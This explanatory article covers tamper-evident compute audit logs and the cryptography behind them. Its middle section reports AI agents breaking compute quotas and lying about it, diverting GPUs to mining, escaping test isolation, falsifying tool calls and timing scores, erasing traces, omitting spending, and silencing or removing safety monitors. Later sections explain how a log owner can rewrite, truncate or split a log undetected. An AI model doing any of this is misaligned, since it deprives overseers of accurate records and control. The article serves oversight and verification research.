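# Audit Logs That an AI Cannot Falsify, and the Detection of Hidden Compute Use

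## What is a compute audit log, and who might falsify it?

A compute audit log is a time-ordered record of the jobs that ran on a set of processors, kept so that someone can later check what a system did. Compute here means processing work done by chips. Each entry covers one job and records who requested it, which chips ran it, when it started and stopped, and who authorised it. Computer security has relied on similar records for decades. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry in a log describes one event, meaning an observable occurrence in one of those assets.

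AI has added two reasons to keep such a log. AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools such as a command line, can start computing jobs on their own, and the people responsible for the agents need to know how much compute those jobs used. Governments have also begun to impose duties that depend on the amount of compute used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a unit explained below. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, splits compliance checking into two problems: whether a declared amount of training compute is right, and whether any training run went undeclared. A trustworthy log helps with the first problem, but the second requires other evidence because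 undeclared runs by definition have no entry in the log.

### One entry, field by field

The entry below is invented, but most of its fields have counterparts in Slurm, a widely used scheduler (the program that assigns waiting jobs to a cluster's machines). The manual for SchedMD's *sacct*, the command that displays Slurm's accounting data, lists user, account, allocated resources, start and end times, service class and final state among the fields available for each job.

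| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 70562 | The scheduler's number for the job |
| Requested by | research-agent-3, for user k.lind | The agent that submitted the job and the person it was working for |
| Account | retrieval-project | The budget that pays for the job |
| Chips | 64 accelerators on machines n101 to n108 | The hardware that the scheduler set aside |
| Start | 2026-11-03, 08:00:00 UTC | When the chips began work on the job |
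| End | 2026-11-03, 20:00:00 UTC | When the scheduler released them |
| Quota | 768 of 1,000 chip-hours for November | The share of the account's monthly allowance that the job consumed |
| Authority | Grant g-2207: up to 64 chips for 12 hours, approved by k.lind | The permission under which the scheduler accepted the job |
| Declared work | Serving | The job's stated purpose, here answering queries with a finished model |
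| Outcome | Completed without error | How the job ended |

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. The sample entry covers all of these and adds quota and authority, which matter for checking whether a job was allowed, as well as whether it ran. The catalogue also calls for time stamps in Coordinated Universal Time or at a known offset from it. Time stamps are especially important in a compute log because a job's start and end times determine how large it was.

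The authority field is only as reliable as the record that supports it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) contrasts two constructed log entries for an agent that sends email. One names a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorisation server issued and keeps its own record of. The other notes only that a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own interface, so an auditor can establish only that the interface logged a click under somebody's account. To check the sample entry, an auditor would look for g-2207 in the records of the server that issued it.

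Declared work is the least reliable field in the log. The scheduler can detect that 64 chips were occupied, but whoever submitted the job supplies its description. Slurm can also record a job's energy use, which might help test the description, but according to SchedMD's manual, the figure reflects the job's real consumption only when no other job shared its machines.

### Chip-hours and FLOP

A chip-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, so the sample job used 64 × 12 = 768 chip-hours. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure an amount of work. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a rate, and confusing the two is a common source of error. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the conversion that a cloud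 provider would use in an audit:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak rate that it achieves. Suppose each chip in the sample job has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation. Twelve hours contain 43,200 seconds, so the job performed 10^15 × 0.4 × 43,200 × 64, or about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. That is roughly 1/9,000 of the EU's threshold. At the same utilisation, a training run would need about 6.9 million chip-hours to reach the threshold.

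The chip-hours come straight from the entry, but the FLOP figure depends on an estimate of utilisation. The same job comes to 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.4 × 10^21 at 50%, and the sample entry would be the same in both cases. Where nobody has measured utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let the provider apply a default value to the billed hours or infer utilisation from power consumption. It seems sensible to establish the chip-hours first and treat the FLOP figure as a range. Erben and colleagues call this way of calculating FLOP the hardware-based approach. They also describe a parameter-based approach, which estimates the operations from the model itself, and one of the checks they discuss is whether the two approaches agree.

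The 64 chips together have a peak rate of 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A rule that limited the capacity available to a customer at any moment would be based on this rate, whereas a rule about training runs would be based on the total number of operations.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash. If someone changes the end time in the sample entry from 20:00 to 10:00, the hash comes out entirely different, and nobody can feasibly construct another entry that produces the old one. A verifier who noted the hash in November can therefore detect an edit in December without having kept the entry itself. Computing a hash requires no secret, however. An intruder who edits the entry can also compute a fresh hash and put it in place of the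 old one, so the hash protects the entry only if a copy sits somewhere the intruder cannot reach. (A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, extends this protection to a whole log.)

A message authentication code adds a secret key. The writer feeds the entry and the key into a function and stores the result, called a tag, beside the entry. A checker who holds the same key repeats the calculation and compares the tags. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid tag for an altered entry. Because the writer and checker share one key, either could have produced any given tag. A logging service can use authentication codes to catch an agent that edits old entries, as long as the agent cannot read the key. They do little for a regulator who doubts the operator, because an operator with the key can alter an entry and tag it again.

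The writer of a log entry creates a digital signature with a private key, usually by signing a hash of the entry. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make new signatures. NIST lists signed hashes among the ways to protect audit information, since the public key can be shared freely while the private key stays secret. Signatures also support non-repudiation, which means a signer cannot credibly deny later that the entry came from the holder of that key. An operator can also sign a false entry, so a valid signature does not show that the entry is true.

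### Who might falsify the record

How effective these tools are depends on who wants to falsify the log and what they can write to. For compute, the parties that matter are the AI agent, the harness that runs it, and the operator (the person or organisation that runs the AI system and its machines).

An agent can write wherever its tools and permissions allow. This normally includes its working files and the text of its job requests, so it may well supply the declared purpose of its own jobs. It can often write to its own log as well. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file in JSON, a plain-text format, and malicious skills or tools can overwrite it. Operating systems protect their logs better, with strict file permissions and append-only settings that allow new lines but block edits to old ones. An agent could also overwrite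 its own log file if its tools run with the same permissions as a malicious tool. By contrast, an agent doesn't ordinarily need to write to the scheduler's database, and a careful operator gives it no way to do so.

The harness is the software that passes the agent's tool calls to the computer, and it usually writes the agent's log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept an append-only log, but the running software itself wrote it. Every message passes through the harness, so it can drop or add one as it writes the log, without tampering with a file afterwards. Messages can also go unrecorded without bad intent. During the study, one widely used harness, run exactly as released, refused some of the model's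 replies and recorded neither the replies nor the refusals. An agent that can edit the harness's code can falsify the log in any way the harness could.

An operator controls the machines, and with them the scheduler's database, the clocks and usually the signing keys. Some of this power is part of ordinary administration. For example, SchedMD documents a Slurm tool that lets an administrator modify certain fields of a job's record, including its comments and tracked resources, and fill in an end time for jobs that the system has lost track of. NIST warns that people with privileged access who are being audited may block the auditing or modify the records, and it recommends restricting control over logging to a subset of privileged users. This is good advice within an organisation, but it offers little to an outsider who suspects the whole organisation, because the same management appoints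 both the users who control logging and the other privileged users. The operator normally cannot rewrite records held by others, such as a chip supplier's sales ledger, an electricity company's meter readings or, if the operator rents access to a model, the model provider's copy of each call.

An agent that hides its compute use from its operator thus poses a different problem from an operator that hides compute from an outside verifier. When the operator is checking an agent, the scheduler's log is a good second record, because neither the agent nor the harness writes it. When a regulator, a customer or a treaty partner is checking the operator, that same log comes from the party being checked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has agent developers build the logging and deployers configure log protection and tamper-evidence. That division suits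 checks on an agent, but it doesn't settle how to check an operator, since the deployer is generally the operator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about AI systems, and lists the verification of compute workloads as an unsolved problem.

Within a single scheme, the party that keeps the logs can become the one with a reason to falsify them. In the audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, a cloud provider compiles allocation logs and billing records for each customer. The customer cannot edit these records, so they are fairly strong evidence about the customer. But the audit could also be used to enforce a cap on how much compute a foreign provider may supply, and US authorities would then judge the provider by figures it had calculated itself. The proposed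 comparison with billed hours would expose careless bookkeeping, but a provider could defeat it by making its records agree.

### Four ways a record can mislead

Dai and colleagues name three ways an agent's record can be wrong: rewrite, omission and fabrication. All three apply to compute. Someone might change the sample entry after the job has ended, reducing 64 chips to 16 and 768 chip-hours to 192. The entry might be missing, though the rest of the log can still look orderly. Or someone might have invented the entry for a job that never ran, perhaps to account for chips that were busy with other work.

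A fourth fault in compute logs is an entry with accurate figures but the wrong label. The sample entry could list every chip and minute correctly but label the job as serving a finished model when it was training a new one. The chip-hours would still add up. The label matters because thresholds such as the EU's count training compute. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this fault with a monitor that uses the electric current chips draw to look for hidden training among declared workloads. False labels can also weaken such a monitor. In the paper, when the reference data for declared work included some training, the monitor began to miss hidden training and raised no alarm.

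A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were recorded. It has completeness if every event of the relevant kind has an entry. It is tamper-evident if its construction lets a checker detect later changes, whether or not it prevents them.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and tamper-evidence lets a verifier test for this. A suitable construction also reveals entries that were removed or inserted later, but it cannot detect an entry that the harness falsified when first writing it. A log is complete if no entry is left out, and testing this requires a separate account of what ran. An entry invented at the time of writing violates neither property. It lacks what financial auditors call occurrence, meaning that the recorded event really happened, and Zhao and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents. A mislabelled entry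 satisfies all three properties, because the job took place, the log includes it and nobody has changed the entry since. To expose it, a verifier needs evidence from outside the log about what the chips were computing.

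## Have AI systems hidden their resource use or altered records?

AI agents have used compute without permission, given false accounts of what they did and falsified parts of their own records. Most documented cases come from tests or developers' internal systems, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Compute used without permission

OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report issued with the models, describes an early case from a test by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception. The agent had an urgent training task and a quota of 100 compute credits, which was too few for the job and which it was told not to modify. It raised the limit of a subagent, a second agent working under its direction, from 100 to 500 credits and delegated the run. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual allocation, the agent replied that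 it had stayed within the original limit, which was inconsistent with the quota setting, and made up another reason for the experiment's success.

In such tests, Apollo gives the model a goal and strongly nudges it to pursue it. The result shows that the agent would break a compute limit and lie about it under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Both models are now well out of date, and they scored lower than their predecessor, o1, on Apollo's tests for scheming.

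In one case that nobody had staged as a test, Alibaba's agent model ROME took graphics processors meant for its own training and used them to mine cryptocurrency without instruction or authorisation, as Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports. The model's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), recounts how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers early one morning. The alerts included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as a break-in from outside.

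ROME is a case of diverted compute, not altered records. A scheduler's log could have shown those processors as assigned to training, which would have been accurate but incomplete. The firewall detected the activity because it produced suspicious network traffic. Unauthorised work that stayed inside the cluster might not have produced such traffic.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used other companies' machines. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the agents reached the internet, ran commands in a container that someone else had rented from a cloud provider, and executed code on 41 production workers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI's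 scheduler could not be expected to record work on hardware that OpenAI did not run.

Comparing records from Hugging Face and OpenAI established who was responsible for a break-in that Hugging Face disclosed on July 16. After an alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third party. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and an OpenAI hostname. There were signs as early as June 27, when a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

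### Altered records

Agents have also changed the measurements used to evaluate them. The o3 system card reports an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, in which one task was to speed up an operation on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring so that the running time, which was the record of the operation's resource use, appeared implausibly short.

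The largest body of evidence comes from the ExploitGym agents. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent reasoned and did, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board shared by some 1,200 agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These transcripts misrepresented what the agent had run or what the tool had returned. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Many agents also aimed to edit or delete earlier entries, but the investigators saw none succeed by July 13, the end of the period they covered.

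Nobody had encouraged the agents to do this. Their instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through that flaw. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by other means, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. In every case METR saw, the agents that reasoned about manipulating their transcripts meant to fool this scorer, not people.

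The agents' recorded reasoning did much to expose them, because they discussed their plans there with little disguise. Some agents edited log files they could reach, but a separate mechanism produced the transcripts that METR read, so the edits did not affect those transcripts. This is direct evidence for keeping records out of an agent's reach.

The 7% figure is best read as a minimum, because the automated search missed several cases the investigators knew of, and subtler falsification would have been harder to detect. There was so much material that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the two models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation did not cover the further access to OpenAI's infrastructure that agents gained after July 13. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.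 It states that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except what it notes.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The agents had faked tool results before the transcript recorded them, so both statements could be true if OpenAI means only that nobody changed an entry after the system had written it. But OpenAI's wording is not limited to later changes, and METR's findings do not address the difference because METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. METR gives a count and a worked example, so it seems prudent to assume that a capable agent can get false content into a transcript. Neither organisation found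 that an agent had rewritten a protected transcript.

Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity firm, analysed the activity of OpenAI agents that targeted Australian government sites and other public bodies between March and September 2026. It found that agents had tried to erase traces of their activity after gaining unauthorised access, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. The incidents appear to have begun with innocent tasks, such as gathering health statistics, so nothing suggests that anyone had pushed the agents towards concealment. Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. An agent that clears up after a task can leave much the same gaps as one that is hiding something, and the activity alone may not distinguish them.

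### Omitted spending and weakened monitoring

A report can mislead by omission. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. The wallet's transaction history could expose such an omission. The equivalent check for compute is to reconcile quota, scheduler and billing records. The omission is weaker evidence of deceit than the denial in Apollo's quota test, where the agent answered a direct question falsely. An agent may leave out a detail because it misjudges what the reader needs.

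On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents had weakened its misalignment monitor, which watches for unintended behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both. In the first, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor held up the work, the agent at first concluded that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed itself and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor continued to record its findings, but no human received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent, which was true but omitted the suppression of the alerts.

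The second agent, running GPT-6 Astra, was copying part of a software system on October 6. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the work, it passed on a looser version of that requirement, and the finished code lacked both the monitor and the test that guaranteed it. The agent reported the job as done without mentioning these omissions. When the user asked about the monitor, the agent replied that it had not removed any monitoring system in operation, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). OpenAI classes this answer as false, though it is narrower than a plain denial.

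OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, although neither run stopped automatically. It also reported several cases more directly relevant to compute records, in which an agent that was itself still monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. An operator that tracks only its agents could miss compute used by the jobs they launch. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable the monitor, and it plans to terminate workloads that don't meet its monitoring requirements.

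### Ability, pressure and intent

These cases, often grouped together as AI deception, support different conclusions. There is little doubt that AI systems are able to deceive. In experiments reported in the o3 system card, Apollo explicitly instructed the model to sabotage another model. OpenAI notes that these experiments measure how well o3 can do this and don't show whether it is inclined to. METR's transcripts establish that agents could falsify tool calls in a working system. They don't show that 96 agents discovered how to do this independently, because agents shared their techniques on the message board and others copied them.

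Pressure explains much of the behaviour. Apollo's agent had too few credits for an urgent job, and many of the ExploitGym agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The surrounding software also matters. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's products. That result concerns break-ins and may not carry over to false reporting. Agents can also weaken oversight when their task is possible, as the October agents did during ordinary engineering work.

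Intent is the hardest to establish. There is good evidence that agents intended to fool the automated scorer, because they wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to. METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to escape detection by humans. The clearest examples involved misleading descriptions of malicious changes that agents submitted to Hugging Face. Agents gave people false answers in the quota case and the second October case, but the answers alone do not show why. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI has not determined whether its October agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

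OpenAI plans to investigate with paired evaluations, which could compare an agent's behaviour on tasks that differ only in whether a monitor is at stake. It also plans to restart agents repeatedly from the same point to see how they continue, and to examine the models' activations, the internal numerical states from which they produce their output. If agents drop monitors more readily than other components, that would suggest evasion; otherwise, it would point to carelessness. The answer matters for training future models, but less for designing a log, since the operator loses the same information either way.

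### Why the cases give no rate

Calculating a rate requires knowing the number of opportunities as well as the number of incidents, and the disclosed cases rarely include the number of opportunities. Even METR's 7% applies to an unusual group, because OpenAI selected most of those transcripts by searching the tens of thousands of agents it had launched for ones that had used the message board. If no other agent had falsified anything, the overall share would be below 1%, but the investigation did not examine the rest.

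Disclosure is also patchy. Fortune (2026) reports that no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though the EU's AI Act may. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The company was responding to an incident that it had not made public, and that the public learned about from a record OpenAI did not control. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

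OpenAI appears often in these cases partly because it and its investigators have published so much. In a July 2026 cyber evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. According to OpenAI's account of third-party evaluations, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. These events did not concern altered records, but they show that ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be misleading. Any count also leaves out concealment that succeeded.

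Running models on a fixed set of tasks avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result allows a comparison of the two models if the detector works equally well on both. It does not show how often either model falsified records, because the flags also cover other kinds of misaligned behaviour. A lower rate also does not rule out individual failures, since Astra was the model that removed its monitor on October 6.

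## How does cryptography reveal a changed log?

Some of the ExploitGym agents edited log files they could reach. Cryptography can make such edits and deletions detectable, but it cannot prevent them. Detection requires someone to compare the log with a record the editor could not alter. That record may be a single hash in a regulator's files or a set of signed statements held by organisations in several countries.

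### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each log entry to all the entries before it. The logging program computes

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the sign || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value, often a row of zeros. The program stores h_i beside entry i. Because h_2 goes into the calculation of h_3, and h_3 into that of h_4, the last hash, or head, depends on every entry in the log.

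The table shows four jobs, including job 70562 from the sample entry. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. Somebody has changed job 70562 from 64 chips to 16, which cuts the log's total from 936 chip-hours to 360.

| Entry | Job | Chips × hours | Chip-hours | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70561 | 16 × 2 | 32 | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| 2 | 70562 | 64 × 12, now 16 × 12 | 768, now 192 | e07b | 35da |
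| 3 | 70563 | 8 × 5 | 40 | 1f92 | c86e |
| 4 | 70564 | 32 × 3 | 96 | b3d8 | 704f |

A verifier starts from h_0 and repeats the calculation. The first hash matches, but the second comes out as 35da where the log has e07b, so the verifier knows something changed at entry 2. Replacing e07b with 35da would only move the mismatch to entry 3, because the program computed that entry's hash, 1f92, from e07b.

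But hashing requires no secret, so anyone who controls the whole file can recompute every hash from the edit onwards and produce a valid chain that ends in 704f. A verifier will notice only if they saved b3d8 somewhere else before the edit.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still verify, because the chain doesn't record where it should end. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe both problems in their own software, which screens genome-editing plans written by AI agents and keeps a hash-chained audit log. Their verification routine can therefore check the log against a head hash and an entry count stored separately. In the released version, however, a single administrator controls both the log and the verifier. The chain can still detect accidental damage and edits by ordinary users, but the administrator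 could rewrite it unnoticed.

A hash chain is a reasonable defence against an agent if the operator stores its head (the latest hash) where the agent cannot overwrite it. It gives an outside verifier almost no protection against the operator until someone outside the operator's control has a copy of the head.

### Keys that change with every entry

Computing the links with a message authentication code would stop an intruder who lacks the secret key from rewriting the log undetected. But the key is normally stored on the machine that writes the log, so an intruder who takes over that machine gets the key and can rewrite every entry.

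The remedy is to change the key after each entry and destroy the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit the cryptographers Bellare and Yee with first defining the property this achieves, known as forward integrity or forward security: an intruder who breaks in today cannot undetectably change what the machine wrote yesterday. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, set out a full protocol. It involves a logging machine, which an intruder may one day take over, and a trusted machine that the logging machine contacts only now and then. The two begin by sharing a secret key, A_1. For each entry i, the logging machine then does the following:

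1. It adds the entry to a hash chain and obtains the chain value Y_i.
2. It computes a tag, Z_i = MAC(A_i, Y_i), and stores the tag with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, A_(i+1), by hashing A_i together with a fixed label.
4. It erases A_i.

The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can derive every later key and check every tag. An intruder who steals a key can derive only the keys that come after it. Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine after the four jobs in the table and finds A_5. To change job 70562, the intruder would need a new tag under A_2, and new tags under A_3 and A_4 because the chain values of the later entries would also change. The machine has erased all three keys, and nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards to recover them. This leaves a small gap, because an entry is unprotected if the intruder arrives after the machine has written it but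 before the machine has replaced the key.

The protocol also encrypts each entry with a key derived from an authentication key and the entry's type. The trusted machine can release the keys for some types and withhold the rest, so a regulator could, for example, read the entries for training jobs without being able to read or alter the others.

None of this protects entries written after the break-in, when, as Schneier and Kelsey say, the machine will write whatever the intruder wants. In a message reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey repeated that these logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy at the time of writing. An agent that gained control of the logging machine on Tuesday could not reduce the chip-hours recorded for Monday, but it could under-report its own use from Tuesday onwards.

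Forward security is much weaker against an operator that runs the logging machine. The protocol assumes that the machine erases its old keys, but the operator could keep a copy. Hardware that never releases the key to the operator would prevent this, if a verifier has good reason to trust the hardware.

Truncation is still a problem. Ma and Tsudik point out that an intruder can delete the most recent entries before the trusted machine receives them, because that machine has no count of the entries it should receive. These are the entries an intruder is most likely to want gone, since they cover the period just before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey's protocol solves this for a finished log by requiring a closing record that nobody can forge once the keys are gone, but the log of a working cluster may stay open for years.

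Ma and Tsudik propose combining each new tag with a single running tag for the whole log and erasing the individual ones. An intruder then finds one tag that covers everything so far and cannot undo the effect of the last few entries on it. However, checking a single job then requires checking the entire log, unless the system also keeps the individual tags and uses a more elaborate scheme to prevent their misuse. A later thesis, *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, describes its own schemes as the first with formally proven protection against truncation.

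Ma and Tsudik found another weakness in designs where only the trusted machine holds the verification key. Anyone else must ask that machine for help to check the log, and may accept an altered log if the machine has not yet received all the entries and checked every tag. Public-key signatures avoid this dependence. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used them to separate writing a log from verifying it, so a verifier needs no secret that could also be used to forge entries. According to Ma and Tsudik, Logcrypt was still vulnerable to truncation.

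Forward security is more useful when the two machines are in contact less often. Schneier and Kelsey note that with a fast, reliable and permanent connection, the logging machine could send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it was written. Machines in a data centre usually have such a connection, so forward security there matters mainly for entries waiting in a buffer because the receiving server is down, and for clusters that an operator has deliberately cut off from other networks.

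### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is slow to audit. To show that job 70562 belongs to a chain with a given head, the operator has to supply something for every later entry, even if there are millions of them. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a short proof is enough. For the four jobs in the table, the logging program first hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then combines them in pairs:

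ab = H(a || b)

cd = H(c || d)

root = H(ab || cd)

Changing any entry changes the root, just as it changes the head of a chain. An inclusion proof for job 70562 consists of two hashes, a and cd. The verifier hashes the disclosed entry to get b, combines it with a to get ab, combines that with cd, and checks that the result equals the root they already hold. They do not need to see the other three jobs.

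Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working log of AI agents' actions on personal computers and reports measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries. That is 14 hashes, the number expected for a log of more than 8,192 (2^13) and up to 16,384 (2^14) entries.

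An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log. A verifier who holds a root from October and another from November also needs to know that the November log still contains everything from October, in the same order. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a growing Merkle tree, the history tree, that can prove this. They call the proof an incremental proof, though most later work calls it a consistency proof. The simplest case is a log that has grown from four entries to eight. The new root is the hash of two halves, and the left half is exactly the old root:

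new root = H(old root || hash of entries 5 to 8)

The operator supplies the hash of the right half, and the verifier combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If someone has changed, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, the two will not match. When the old log does not fill exactly half of the tree, the proof needs a few more hashes, but its length still grows only with the logarithm of the log's size.

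For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of about 3 kilobytes for a randomly chosen event, compared with 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain. The 3-kilobyte proof is longer than a bare inclusion path because it has to lead to both the chosen event and the newest one. On one processor core, their prototype handled 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures. Few schedulers start jobs nearly that fast, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a compute log, even on hardware from 2009.

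Their tree can also carry summaries. In a banking log, each node could store the largest transaction beneath it, and the hashes would cover these figures too. An auditor could then ask for all transactions above some amount and check that none are missing from the list. The same method would work for jobs above a given number of chip-hours, which is close to what a regulator with a compute threshold would want to see. It works only if whoever submits an entry states its size correctly. The method also lets an operator purge entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else, which is useful when a log contains personal data.

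A Merkle tree alone has the same weakness as a hash chain. Somebody who controls the storage can rebuild the whole tree around a false entry. Zhang says that his system does not defend against a person with full administrative access to the computer. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, whatever its data structure. If the operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can change the entries under that root without risk.

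### Checkpoints and timestamps

A checkpoint is a statement of the log's size and latest root, signed by the operator and held by a party that does not control the log. For the four jobs, it would state that the log has four entries and give the root. If the operator later rewrote job 70562, the log's root would no longer match the checkpoint. If the operator deleted the last two entries, neither the root nor the size would match. The signature prevents the operator from claiming that the verifier made up the checkpoint.

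A checkpoint does not cover entries written after it. If an operator issues a checkpoint every hour, someone who controls the log can rewrite up to an hour of entries without contradicting any signed checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window but cannot eliminate it. The interval matters more for a log of tool calls, where a lot can happen in an hour, than for a log of a training run that lasts weeks.

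A checkpoint also needs a date that the operator did not choose. Otherwise, if nobody had been collecting the checkpoints, an operator could produce a whole year's log in December and date them from January onwards. A timestamping authority solves this by receiving a hash, adding the time and signing the two together. The authority never sees the log. Crosby and Wallach mention an older method with the same effect, publishing the root in a newspaper.

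The timestamp establishes that the log existed in this form by a certain time, but not that the entries are true or that the events happened at the recorded times. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) combines a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log to seal the record of an agent's run. Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering in his tests, but he acknowledges that no later check in the system would detect a false record signed with the proper key.

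A timestamp also does not show that there is only one log. An operator could keep two versions, have both stamped, and give one to the regulator and the other to a customer. Each version would be internally consistent and come with valid proofs. Cryptographers call this a split view, or equivocation. It is a realistic concern for compute logs, because an operator may want to report less compute use to a regulator than to its investors. Readers can detect a split view only if they, or someone acting for them, compare what they received.

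### Witnesses and Certificate Transparency

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log's checkpoints. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that when a log sends a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the last one it signed for the log. It signs only if the proof is valid. A reader who trusts one witness can therefore be confident that entries have only been added, never changed or removed, in the version of the log that this witness received.

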